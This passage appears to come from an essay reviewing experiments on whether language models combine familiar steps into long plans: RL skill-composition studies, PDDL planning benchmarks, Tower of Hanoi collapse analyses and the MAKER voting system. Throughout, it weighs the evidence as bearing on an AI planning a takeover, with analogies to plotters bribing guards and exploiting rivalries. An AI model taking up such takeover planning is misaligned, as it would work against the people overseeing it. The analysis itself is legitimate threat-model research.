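Choosing between known methods also depended on earlier examples. In the main experiment of Krishnamurthy and colleagues, some models were trained only on solutions that work forwards through the operations, while others were also trained on solutions that start from the result and undo the operations. Reinforcement learning taught the second group which method suits which problem, and their accuracy on longer problems rose from 47 to 96 per cent. The forward-only models' accuracy rose from 57 to 58 per cent. They could have found the backward method, since it needs only ordinary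 arithmetic, but reinforcement learning did not lead them to it.

### Larger steps that nobody supplied

In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a transformer from scratch on an invented grammar so they could be certain what it had already seen. Each rule links a letter to a longer string, such as *c* to *ae* or *a* to *bc*, and the model may replace either side with the other. It first learned from long chains of these replacements, made one rule at a time.

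The researchers then gave the model long strings to shrink to a single letter each, and rewarded it only for the right final letter. They limited the length of its output, so it couldn't finish the harder problems by applying one rule at a time. In 1,024 attempts per problem, the original model solved 10 of the 16 easiest test problems and none of the 32 hardest. After reinforcement learning, the model solved hard problems reliably within 16 attempts.

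The trained model did this by taking larger steps. To shrink *bae*, the original model would replace *ae* with *c* and then *bc* with *a*, but the trained model learned to write *a* directly. Abdulsalam and colleagues call this a macro. The idea is the same as Korf's macros for Rubik's cube, except that a program found Korf's sequences by search and stored them in a table, while this model learned its macros in training. The model began to use macros more often after about 5,000 rounds of training, and used them more than single rules after about 12,500. By the end, most of the macros it used had already appeared at earlier checkpoints. It also learned to apply two unrelated rules at once.

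Training changed the level of detail at which the model worked. At the start it had a precedent for each rule but none for going from *bae* to *a* in one step. Later it had its own successes as precedents. However, when the researchers varied the original chains, whether macros appeared depended on whether the model had learned to string its replacements together into reductions.

The grammar also helps explain why imitation works less well than reinforcement learning. Suppose a model makes G attempts at one problem and n of them succeed. Some habit, such as an invalid shortcut, appears in k⁺ of the successes and k⁻ of the failures. The reinforcement learning method in this experiment makes the habit more or less common in proportion to

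k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n).

Suppose 4 of 16 attempts succeed, and the shortcut appears in 2 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. The shortcut's rate among successes minus its rate among failures is 0.5 − 0.75 = −0.25, so reinforcement learning makes it rarer. Imitation discards the failures and copies the successes, including the two that use the shortcut. In the experiment, imitation produced many shortcuts that broke the rules of the grammar, while reinforcement learning produced few of these and used mostly valid ones.

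The same process may have held back Yuan's third copy. A function that removes adjacent repeats leaves "garden" unchanged, so a model that ignores the function still gets the right answer, and imitation teaches it to keep ignoring it.

Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated the main finding with Qwen3 4B, an ordinary language model, on the task of simplifying logic circuits. The macros the model learned also worked with new variables and in one type of circuit where training had never required them.

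### When the model has to choose the combination

In the string experiments, the problem specifies which functions to use and in what order. Countdown gives only the numbers and the target, so the player has to choose the operations and how to arrange them. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) consider this ability to choose more interesting in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* They object that earlier experiments, including Yuan's, treat composition as applying one skill after another, and so fail to distinguish longer solutions from new kinds of solution.

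They sorted solutions by pattern, so 9/3 + 1 has the pattern A/B + C. To test a new pattern without making the puzzles longer, they kept A/B + C and every four-number pattern built from it out of the training puzzles. The starting model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, could already write such expressions but very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. After reinforcement learning on the remaining patterns, it solved puzzles that needed the missing ones, first with three numbers and then with four. Models trained on three- and four-number puzzles also solved about 70 per cent of five-number puzzles and over 40 per cent of six-number puzzles in at least one of 32 attempts.

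The shape of a pattern strongly affected how soon the model learned it. With four numbers, it first learned balanced patterns such as (A + B) × (C − D), which split the work in half. Patterns such as A/(B − C/D) were the hardest. For example, 8/(3 − 8/3) makes 24, but the bracket equals one third, and there is little reason to aim for that number unless one already plans to divide 8 by it.

Differences in how many examples the model had seen do not fully explain these results. The usual way of generating Countdown puzzles can produce A + B + C + D in 120 ways and A/(B − C/D) in only one, so models see far more of the first. Park and colleagues chose the pattern first and then the numbers, which made all patterns about equally common. Even then, the smallest model was right 88 per cent of the time when it used a balanced pattern with division as the last step, 77 per cent when it divided a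 combination of three numbers by the fourth, and 61 per cent when it divided one number by a combination of the other three.

Park and colleagues attribute the difficulty to looking ahead. A model writes from left to right, so it writes "8 ÷" before the bracket, though whether that is the right start depends on what the other three numbers can make. This resembles the interaction between steps that LeCun considers the main obstacle, because the right first step depends on the result of later ones. But the model can try out sums in its working before it gives an answer, and the gap shrank as models got larger. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, was right 80 per cent of the time on the hard division patterns. On the corresponding subtraction patterns, it did slightly better when the three numbers came second. Looking ahead seems to be another skill that models can improve, though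 it develops late.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) found much less success when models had to combine skills they had practised only separately. They trained Qwen2.5 7B with reinforcement learning on two kinds of mathematics problem, then tested it on problems that require the skills from both. Accuracy on the separate skills often rose sharply. On one kind of geometry problem, it rose by almost 70 percentage points from 13 per cent. Accuracy on the combined problems usually rose by about 6 points or not at all.

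One combination involved the greatest common divisor of whole numbers and the roots of polynomials, meaning the values of x at which a polynomial equals zero. The test asked for the greatest common divisor of two polynomials, for example

x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 = (x² + 1)(x³ − 1) and x⁴ − 3x² − 4 = (x² + 1)(x² − 4).

The answer is x² + 1, but the training problems asked for *real* roots, and x² + 1 has none. A model that finds each polynomial's real roots gets 1 for the first and 2 and −2 for the second, so it would find no shared root and give the wrong answer. To solve the problem, it has to use the fact that polynomials have factors, much as whole numbers do.

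Sun and colleagues deliberately chose problems that can't be solved by using the two skills in turn. Yuan and colleagues attribute the failure to training that never rewarded combining skills. This is plausible, because their own model also failed on pairs after reinforcement learning on single functions, but it can't fully explain the failure if some of the problems need an idea that neither skill contains. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, scores on the two best pairs of skills rose by 7.5 and 15 points without any combined practice, but these gains mostly shrank or disappeared when the researchers replaced a skill with a similar one. Their model was small and dates from 2024, so the experiment is evidence about what this kind of training adds to a small model, not about what AI can do in mathematics.

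### Known operations in unfamiliar states

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of practice on data structures, which are ways for a program to store information. A single operation might insert 4 into the list [1, 2, 3], while a composed task might insert 4, delete the first item and insert 5, with each operation acting on the updated list. The main model was Qwen3 4B.

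Practice on single operations hardly helped with composed tasks, especially those that mixed insertions with deletions, while practice on composed tasks helped with both composed tasks and single operations. This difference makes sense because a composed task starts with a single operation. If a mistake there ruins the final answer, a model that usually gets composed tasks right must also usually get that first operation right.

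For transfer in the other direction, He and colleagues prove a limit:

P(failure on the composed task) ≤ C × ε.

Here ε is the error rate on single operations, and C measures how much more often situations arise in the composed task than in single-operation practice. C is at least the number of operations. With ten operations and an error rate of 1 per cent, up to 10 per cent of composed tasks can therefore fail, even if practice covered the same situations in the same proportions. Suppose that half of all composed tasks reach a certain kind of state at their fifth operation, but only 1 per cent of practice involved such states. C is then at least 50, so the formula can no longer guarantee a failure rate below 50 per cent. A low average error on familiar steps therefore guarantees little if the plan uses them in states that were rare in practice.

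For some tasks, C has no finite value. In the hardest of these, the model had to build several branches of a tree and then merge their results. At many points it could work on either of two branches, a choice that never arises in single-operation practice. According to the proof, a model can therefore be perfect at every operation and still fail the whole task. In the experiment, the model that practised single operations was nearly perfect at them, but its accuracy on the whole task quickly fell to almost zero as the tree grew. Composed practice gave much higher accuracy, though it also fell sharply with tree size.

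A small trial with software tools showed the same pattern. Practice on requests that needed one tool call did not prepare the model for requests that needed several. Some of these calls were independent of one another, so the model may have learned to stop after one, as Yuan's model may have.

Composed practice helped much less when a task called for an operation that the model had not practised. In tests by He and colleagues, the model improved only modestly on two such kinds of task. The first used search trees that store points with several coordinates. In an ordinary search tree, which stores single numbers, the model compares each new number with those already there to decide whether to go left or right. With points, it also has to know which coordinate to compare at each level. The second used stories about medical appointments and space travel, which the model first had to translate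 into tree or graph problems.

Whether these operations are new again depends on how finely they are described. Every comparison in the many-coordinate tree is between two numbers, as in the ordinary tree, so a detailed enough description contains nothing unfamiliar. Translating stories is harder to break down into familiar steps, and it is closer to what somebody planning a takeover has to do. A planner can use a procedure for exploiting rivalry between two allies only if they recognise that the people they are dealing with are allies and rivals.

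### Precedent for a combination and precedent for combining

A precedent for a particular combination is an earlier instance of the same parts in the same arrangement, whereas a precedent for combining is any earlier instance of using one part's result in another. Yuan's model had no precedent for its test pairs but solved most of them after practising with other functions. Sceptics who require a precedent for the particular combination therefore ask for too much. But there is only weak evidence that a model can do without any precedent for combining. Krishnamurthy's second copy failed when it had almost no precedent for using one whole problem's result in another.

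A large language model can easily meet the second requirement in its general form. It has read millions of recipes, computer programs and histories of wars, which show people using the result of one action in the next. It does not need to learn from scratch that steps can follow one another, although narrow training may stop it from applying what it has learned.

The requirement is harder to meet for particular ways of combining. A plotter who bribes a guard to get a key and then uses the key is following a chain of steps, and precedents for chains are common. Now suppose the plotter must choose which guard to bribe today, and the plot will cause the commander to change the guards tomorrow. The right first step then depends on the outcome of a later one, as in the difficult Countdown patterns. Both plans consist of bribes and keys, and both can count as "combining steps", but practice with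 the first kind may not help much with the second. The granularity problem therefore also applies to combining itself, and anyone who cites precedents for combining has to say which kind they mean.

The experiments also relied on problems that a program could check. Yuan's model trained on 50,000 of them, and no comparable supply of checked takeovers exists. A model would therefore have to learn to combine steps in other subjects and transfer that skill to takeovers. Training on string problems improved performance on Countdown, which is some evidence that such transfer can happen. But both are small puzzles with exact answers, and the model that lacked Countdown's component skills did not improve.

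## Language models solving planning problems in which every action is given

The training experiments used short puzzles with a handful of functions. Researchers have also given large language models the kind of problem that planning programs solve, with hundreds of objects and plans that can exceed a thousand steps. The prompt usually contains two files in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), the field's standard notation. The domain file lists every action with its preconditions and effects, and the task file names the objects, the starting state and the goal. The model outputs a list of actions. A checking program then runs the list from the starting state and accepts it only if each action's preconditions hold just before that action runs and the goal is true at the end.

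These problems avoid much of what makes the Spanish conquests hard to interpret. The researchers fix the steps beforehand, so nobody can redescribe a plan afterwards to make it look more familiar. The model is given the definition of every step and has to supply only the order of the steps and the objects each one applies to. It can't try a step and see what happens, so it must commit to the whole plan in advance. However, the definitions also state every effect of each step. A model that solves such a problem can combine known steps, but it may still be unable to foresee effects that nobody has written down.

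### When the worked examples had to match

In 2023, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, 600 blocks-world problems with three to five blocks. It solved about 34 per cent. When they replaced the names of actions and facts, the score fell to 4 per cent with misleading words and 2 per cent with random strings. They also showed GPT-4 a worked example that stated what was true before and after each action, and asked it to simulate its own plan in writing in the same way. This hardly helped. GPT-4 solved 36 per cent of the problems with the ordinary names and 9 per cent with the misleading ones.

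In *Chain of Thoughtlessness?*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) asked how closely a worked example has to resemble the problem before it helps. They used especially easy problems, in which every block starts on the table and the goal is a single tower. The moves can be read from the goal, since "B on C" means putting B on C. The model only has to find the order, which is always from the bottom up. The most closely matched examples showed towers of two or three blocks, while the test problems had up to 20. The table shows the share of 261 such problems that each model solved.

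| Worked examples in the prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| For any planning problem: the state before and after each action | 6.9% | 15.3% | 4.6% |
| For any blocks problem: move everything to the table, then rebuild | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| For this kind of problem only: stack blocks from the table | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Stechly and colleagues concluded that worked examples help only when they nearly match the problem. Even then, accuracy fell quickly as the towers grew taller than those in the examples. Someone who understands how to build a tower of three can build one of ten by repeating the same steps. The models seemed instead to use each example as a template, changing the letters but keeping the structure. This fitted the view that a model needs a precedent for nearly the whole plan, because a model that could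 assemble plans from familiar steps should not have needed such a close example.

An arithmetic test supported the same conclusion. Five models, including GPT-4 Turbo, correctly answered all 118 sums that have two one-digit numbers and a one-digit result. GPT-4 Turbo still failed on long nested expressions made entirely of such sums. Stechly and colleagues inferred that the failures did not come from small errors accumulating. That inference may be premature, because in a long expression the model also has to find the innermost bracket and copy everything else correctly, so sums that were familiar on their own may not have been familiar in that context.

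The table also fits another explanation, that these models may have lacked a procedure for choosing actions rather than a similar plan. The general method for blocks problems helped GPT-4 almost as much as the closely matched examples did, and it helped Claude 3 Opus more. Both of these successful sets included such a procedure, whereas the examples that failed showed only how actions change the state. The models still could not extend the procedure to tall towers, which was discouraging for anyone who expected them to assemble long plans.

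### Fresh tasks with hundreds of objects

Newer models no longer need such help. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 newly generated tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. Some of the blocks-world tasks have 477 blocks and need plans of more than 1,000 steps. The prompt contained two worked examples, both from other domains. Each model had one attempt per task and no access to other software. The paper was first posted in November 2025 and later extended to models from 2026.

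Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. Scorpion Maidu, the best of the three planning programs and the winner of one of the competition's tracks, solved 234 with a limit of 30 minutes per task. When the researchers replaced every name with a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | Did Gemini recognise the disguised domain? |
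|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks world | 29 | 34 | 31 | Yes |
| Floortile: robots paint a pattern | 21 | 25 | 18 | Yes |
| Sokoban: push boxes to their places | 22 | 15 | 14 | Yes |
| Transport: deliver packages | 33 | 30 | 34 | Yes |
| Childsnack: serve sandwiches to children, some with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | No |
| Miconic: take passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | No |
| Rovers: collect samples and send data | 31 | 16 | 15 | No |
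| Spanner: gather spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | No |
| Total | 234 | 245 | 231 | |

Language models improved quickly on the 360 tasks. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, solved none, GPT-4.1 solved 20, and GPT-5 solved 205, including one with a plan of 1,729 steps. The planning programs still use far less computing power, since they run on a single processor core and often finish within seconds.

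The strict view fits these results only if "a similar whole plan" is defined quite loosely. No training text contained a plan for these particular 477 blocks. The training text probably did contain the advice to take everything down and rebuild from the table, which works for every blocks-world task. But that advice is a general procedure, and the model still has to work out hundreds of correct moves to follow it. Someone who counts it as a similar plan no longer disagrees much with the researchers who think models combine familiar parts.

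Gemini's poor results were only loosely related to how much the steps of a plan interact. Steps interact a great deal in Sokoban, because a player can push boxes but not pull them, so a box in a corner stays there. Sokoban was hard for both Gemini and the planning programs. In Miconic, the lift can simply carry one passenger at a time, and the planning programs solved all 45 tasks, but Gemini failed nine. Miconic plans can have more than 1,400 steps, so Gemini probably failed by making a mistake in a long plan rather than by failing to account for how the steps affect each other. Gemini did best in Childsnack and Spanner, where plans repeat the same few actions many times.

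### What disguising the names tests

Unlike a planning program, a language model may depend on the names of the actions and objects. Given "unstack" and "table", it can draw on training text about stacking things and may produce a reasonable plan without using the definitions. Disguising the names prevents the model from finding precedents by their wording.

The disguise does not hide the structure of the problem. Corrêa and colleagues found from Gemini's visible reasoning that it regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains, for example by noticing that something was pushing objects around a grid. It could then use what it had learned about the domain under its usual name. However, recognition hardly explains the overall result, because Gemini solved seven fewer tasks after the disguise both in the four domains it recognised (97, down from 104) and in the four it did not (134,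 down from 141).

The unrecognised domains may still have been familiar to Gemini. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) report in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, that Google shows users only a summary of the model's reasoning, so Gemini may have recognised a domain without the summary mentioning it. A problem can also be familiar in form even if the model never names it. Childsnack and Spanner both involve fetching things and using them somewhere else, and a model will have seen thousands of problems like that. Random names rule out dependence on vocabulary, but they can't rule out that the model has seen problems with a similar structure, and it is hard to imagine a solvable problem with no such precedent.

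### Why other studies found a large drop

Another study seems to contradict these results. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 blocks-world tasks with meaningless ones. The model produced valid plans for 67.5 per cent of the tasks with the original names and 40 per cent with all the names replaced. It always attempted a plan, but more of its actions were malformed or broke a precondition.

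Debnath and colleagues tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024 without the training in long reasoning that came later. They tested no frontier models and make no claim about them. The tasks had two to eight blocks and needed at most ten steps, so they were far smaller than those of Corrêa and colleagues. The sample was also small. The number of tasks solved fell from 27 to 16 in the disguised version, but on separately generated tasks the same model did slightly better in the disguised version, with 35 per cent against 30. The comparison on identical tasks is more reliable, but the true size of the drop is uncertain.

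A drop of this size is also within the range that Corrêa and colleagues found. After the renaming, Qwen could no longer solve 41 per cent of the tasks it had solved before. The loss was also 41 per cent for DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, but 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-4.1 could no longer solve any of the 20 tasks it had solved before. The studies' findings on renaming conflict much less than they appear to from the headline figures, because the studies mostly tested different models.

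The models also differed in how much they could write. Debnath and colleagues limited Qwen to 2,048 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and told it to return only the list of actions. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026), in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, let an open reasoning model called QwQ-32B write without a length limit about puzzles with four blocks. It used about 3,600 tokens on average with the ordinary names and about 16,000 with misleading ones. Its accuracy was 96 per cent with the ordinary names and about a third with the misleading ones. Qwen2.5-32B, a model of the same size without the reasoning training, scored 38 per cent with the ordinary names and zero with the misleading ones.

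Results for other recent models are harder to use. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested two of them on an older and easier set of problems, including some with disguised names. Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper relative of Gemini 3 Pro, averaged about 97 per cent. GPT-5.4 scored between 7 and 49 per cent, depending on the domain. But GPT-5-mini, a smaller and older model from the same company, averaged 77 per cent, so GPT-5.4's low scores may reflect its settings, such as how much reasoning it did before answering. Unusually, another language model judged whether each plan corresponded to a reference solution. Repeating the judgement on the same GPT-5.4 answers changed the score in a single domain by as much as 10 percentage points. The judge may also reject a valid plan because it differs from the reference.

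### Learning what an action means while reasoning

Some disguised names make planning harder than others. Kharlapenko and colleagues gave QwQ-32B the same puzzles in 15 vocabularies, and its accuracy ranged from 5 to 47 per cent. It did worst when the new names suggested a different but coherent activity, such as gardening or a lawsuit, and better when the names were unrelated to each other. With random strings, it recognised the blocks world and finished in about 2,000 tokens. So a wrong precedent can do more harm than a missing one. The model has learned which actions usually follow words like "plant" and "harvest", and it has to set those patterns aside before it can use the puzzle's definitions.

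The researchers also examined the long list of numbers that the network uses to represent a word at each point in the text. At first, the numbers for the action that means "pick up" depended heavily on whether the puzzle called it "attack" or something else. As the model reasoned, the numbers for the same action in different vocabularies became more alike. The similarity levelled off after about 7,000 tokens, around when the model typically stopped examining single actions and started to chain them together.

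To test whether the change mattered, Kharlapenko and colleagues inserted the numbers from late in successful attempts into the early part of new ones. Accuracy rose by up to 10 percentage points in some vocabularies, though by less on average. Numbers averaged over all the vocabularies worked better than numbers from the puzzle's own vocabulary, which suggests that the averaged numbers represented the action's role rather than its name. In the early layers, even random numbers helped somewhat, probably because they weakened the misleading meaning.

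A step can become familiar to a model during training or while the model works on a problem. Here, QwQ-32B had met steps with the same roles under other names, and it wrote thousands of words working out the connection before it tried to assemble a plan. The model it was built from showed nearly the same change when it read QwQ-32B's reasoning. That earlier model could therefore already adapt, and the reasoning training mainly got it to write enough text to do so.

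### Whether the written reasoning is a simulation

The successful models write at length before they answer, and they may use that text to work out states, so none of this can be called planning without simulation. Length alone is weak evidence that they do. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more when the names were random, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. The same plan passes through the same states whatever the names are, so the model presumably used some of the extra text to work out what the names meant.

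Bohnet and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro blocks-world tasks of increasing size and found that, when it succeeded, it used about 47 reasoning tokens for every step of the shortest possible plan. They take this as evidence that the model simulates the plan one step at a time. The steady rate is at least evidence against blind search, in which the amount of computation multiplies with every extra step.

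But in a footnote they mention another possibility, which they call scripting. A model that simulates keeps track of which facts are true after each action, such as whether block A is clear, while a model that follows a script writes out a fixed routine like "unstack everything above A" without tracking them. They think the model's behaviour is closer to simulation but cannot rule out repeated use of a pattern. The token count can't distinguish the two, because a script also grows by a fixed amount with each step.

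The one reasoning summary that they print in full can be read either way. Gemini has to put block 3 on block 16, and both are buried under other blocks. It first traces which blocks are above each of them, which takes some work because the task lists the facts in scrambled order. It then moves those blocks to the table one by one, from the top down, and puts block 3 on block 16. To trace the towers, the model has to reconstruct the *starting* state. After that, it needs only its list of blocks, because moving the top block to the table always exposes the next one and never blocks anything else.

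Corrêa and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often put all the blocks on the table and then rebuilt the towers, even where part of a tower was already correct. Working in this order lets the model avoid the interactions that LeCun considers the main obstacle, even in a plan of several hundred steps.

Bohnet and colleagues also tested tasks in which the interactions are harder to avoid. In their standard tasks, each tower contained one block that the goal mentioned, so the model could dig out each block separately. In a harder version, each tower contained two such blocks. Gemini 3 Pro still solved about 58 per cent of the harder tasks, but it found the shortest plan for only 10 per cent, compared with 21 per cent of the standard tasks, and its valid plans were typically 25 to 35 per cent longer than necessary. The 21 per cent is puzzling, because elsewhere the paper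 describes the standard plans as almost perfectly optimal. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on a less efficient routine. A planner that compared the results of different orders would have avoided at least some of the unnecessary steps, so the model's behaviour looks more like a reliable procedure than extensive lookahead.

Some models search for a plan in their written reasoning, and this can help. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and points out that a plan in the blocks world can satisfy every precondition for many steps while taking apart something useful. Before training, the model often backed out of a line of reasoning and tried another, but it solved nothing. It solved 29 per cent of the tasks after training on correct solutions alone, and 50 per cent after training that also taught it to back out of dead ends. But backing out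 helped with just over 11 per cent of the nearly 700 tasks that only this last version solved. Most of the improvement apparently came from better first attempts.

A study of a board game gives a stronger reason to distrust written lookahead. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had language models play four-in-a-row on a grid of four rows and nine columns. They turned the written reasoning of 14 models into trees of the moves and replies each model had considered, then tried to predict the chosen moves from these trees. For every model they could analyse, they made better predictions when they ignored everything beyond the position immediately after the model's own move.

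Chen and colleagues also edited the reasoning of three models and let them choose again. Deleting everything about the chosen move changed the choice in 32 to 60 per cent of turns. When they put back only the passages about the move and its immediate result, the choice differed from the original in less than 5 per cent. Putting back the passages about later moves made almost no additional difference, so the models had mostly chosen without using the sequences of future moves they had written out.

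A shortsighted player of this game can still make a decent move, but in a planning problem one misplaced block makes the whole plan invalid. To produce its long valid plans, Gemini must therefore either keep an accurate record of the state or follow a routine that doesn't need one. Deleting the intermediate states from its reasoning would help show which, as it did for the small transformers that tracked a turning object, but outside researchers can't do this while Google releases only summaries of that reasoning.

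## Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping solved one move at a time

Researchers can give a model a routine and measure how long the model follows it correctly, rather than trying to work out whether it is following one. Several groups have done this with Tower of Hanoi and Checkers Jumping, two old puzzles in which each step is a single move, chosen from at most three legal ones. If a long plan required only small, familiar steps, these puzzles should be easy.

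In the Tower of Hanoi, n disks of different sizes sit on one of three pegs, stacked in order of size with the largest at the bottom. A player moves one top disk at a time, never onto a smaller disk, until the whole stack is on another peg. The largest disk can move only after the other n − 1 have gone to the spare peg, and those must then go back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n disks take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Ten disks take 1,023 moves and 20 disks take 1,048,575.

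Checkers Jumping uses a row of 2n + 1 cells, with n red checkers on the left, n blue ones on the right and an empty cell between them. The goal is to swap the two colours. A checker can slide forward into the empty cell or jump into it over one checker of the other colour, but never move back. Every red checker has to pass every blue one, which takes n² jumps, and 2n slides cover the remaining distance. Every solution therefore has n² + 2n moves, or (n + 1)² − 1. With 13 checkers of each colour, a solution takes only 195 moves, but one wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable, whereas in the Tower of Hanoi a player can always move a disk back.

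### The Illusion of Thinking and its critics

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, made these two puzzles well known. It tested reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 on them and two others, using a program to check every move. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. The models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks and soon reached zero. In Checkers Jumping it collapsed at around n = 4, which takes 24 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning as the puzzles got harder, although they had room for more.

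Shojaee and colleagues then put an algorithm into the prompt, expecting that following one would be much easier than finding one. The models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle sizes. But the two algorithms left the models very different amounts of work. The Tower of Hanoi algorithm determines every move, though the solver has to remember which part of which sub-problem it is working on. The Checkers Jumping algorithm is only a backtracking search, which tries each legal move and goes back if it leads nowhere, so the model still has to find out which moves work.

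Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiment. At ten tokens per move, a 13-disk solution does not fit into the 64,000 tokens the models could write, and some models wrote that they were stopping early to keep the answer short. Some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Lawsen also asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and three other models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, which has 32,767 moves. The models wrote such programs with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen could not afford enough trials for firm statistics.

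In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the largest towers and the disputed river crossings but kept their conclusion. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50, long before the models ran out of space, which answers the objection about length. They rejected the test in which models write a program because such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. If so, the models had a precedent for the whole strategy, could write it down, and still went wrong when they carried it out move by move.

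Precedent may also explain why Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by the fourth move of a river crossing that takes only 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the web contains few examples of the larger river crossings.

### How small errors produce a sudden collapse

If a model makes each move correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, it completes L moves with probability p^L. At p = 0.99, it solves Tower of Hanoi with five disks 73 per cent of the time, with seven disks 28 per cent and with nine disks 0.6 per cent. The success rate falls because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves, even though the model's accuracy on each move stays the same.

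Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, report sudden collapses in newer models too, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, across nine kinds of puzzle. They argue that a model following an algorithm would get worse gradually, so a sudden collapse points to brittle shortcuts. But they also give the p^L calculation, which predicts a sudden collapse for the Tower of Hanoi even without shortcuts, so the shape of the curve can't show whether a model is following an algorithm or using shortcuts.

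A better test requires the model to work out only the individual moves. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, asked three reasoning models for the first c moves with ten disks. They numbered the disks in random order, so that a memorised solution would not help, and supplied a rule for which disk to move. The rule is to write the move number in binary and find the position of the last 1, counting from the right. Move 12, for example, is 1100, whose last 1 is third from the right, so the third-smallest disk moves. Accuracy still fell sharply as c grew.

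Independent errors did not fit their results well. Raju and Netrapalli propose instead that slight errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer picks out relevant earlier text, build up until they change the output. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy is

1 − e^(−1/(rc²)),

where r measures the noise. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98 per cent for 50 moves, 63 per cent for 100 and 22 per cent for 200. The formula fitted most of their eight tasks closely, which is decent evidence that collapse can come from noise, although a good fit does not prove that the noise arises in the way they describe.

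*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separated planning from execution even more completely. The models received a table that gave each word a number, then lists of words whose numbers they had to add to a running total. Models that answered without written reasoning made more mistakes per step as the task went on, partly because seeing their own earlier mistakes made new ones more likely. Reasoning models did not have this problem, and GPT-5 carried out more than 2,100 steps in a single response. Hiding earlier answers might help weaker models.

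### A million moves and a vote on each

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) describe MAKER, a system that makes a new call to a language model for every move. Each call receives only the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position. It returns one move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. With GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without reasoning training, MAKER solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error.

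Besides hiding the history, MAKER has to correct errors, because the model got roughly one move in 1,000 wrong and an uncorrected run would have gone wrong early. It asks the model for each move several times and accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other answer.

To see how well this works, suppose each vote is right with probability p and otherwise goes to one particular wrong answer. Take any series of votes that the right answer wins, with w wrong votes and w + k right ones. Its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping right and wrong votes gives a series that the wrong answer wins, with probability (1 − p)^(w+k) × p^w. The first probability is always (p/(1 − p))^k times the second, whatever w is. Since every winning series has such a mirror image, the total chances of winning and losing have the same ratio. They add up to 1, so

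P(the right answer wins) = p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

The table uses p = 0.99, which is worse than the model's actual accuracy.

| Votes ahead needed (k) | Chance that a wrong move wins | Chance of 1,048,575 right moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷ |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Raising the required margin by one vote makes an error on any move about 99 times less likely and takes roughly one extra call per move. Meyerson and colleagues used a margin of three votes. At an accuracy of 99.9 per cent, that margin gives about a 99.9 per cent chance of a run without errors.

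This kind of correction needs far fewer calls when the steps are small. If each call had to make 1,000 moves at 99 per cent accuracy per move, only about one response in 23,000 would be entirely right, and voting between whole responses would take an enormous number of calls.

The calculation assumes that repeated calls make independent mistakes. In a trial on 10,000 random moves, no move was wrong in both of two runs. In the full run, errors repeated on the same move more often than chance would predict, and Meyerson and colleagues reduced these repeats by discarding badly formatted and very long responses. A long response usually meant that the model had misread the position and was producing conflicting arguments. One move took 18 votes. In the wrong answers, the model treated disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, as if it were on top, and put disk 13 on it.

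Voting favours the model's most common answer, so it lowers accuracy when a particular wrong answer is more likely than the right one. Suppose 40 per cent of votes are right and the other 60 per cent agree on the same mistake. If voting stops once one answer leads by three votes, the right answer wins 23 per cent of the time. If the required lead is ten, it wins less than 2 per cent of the time.

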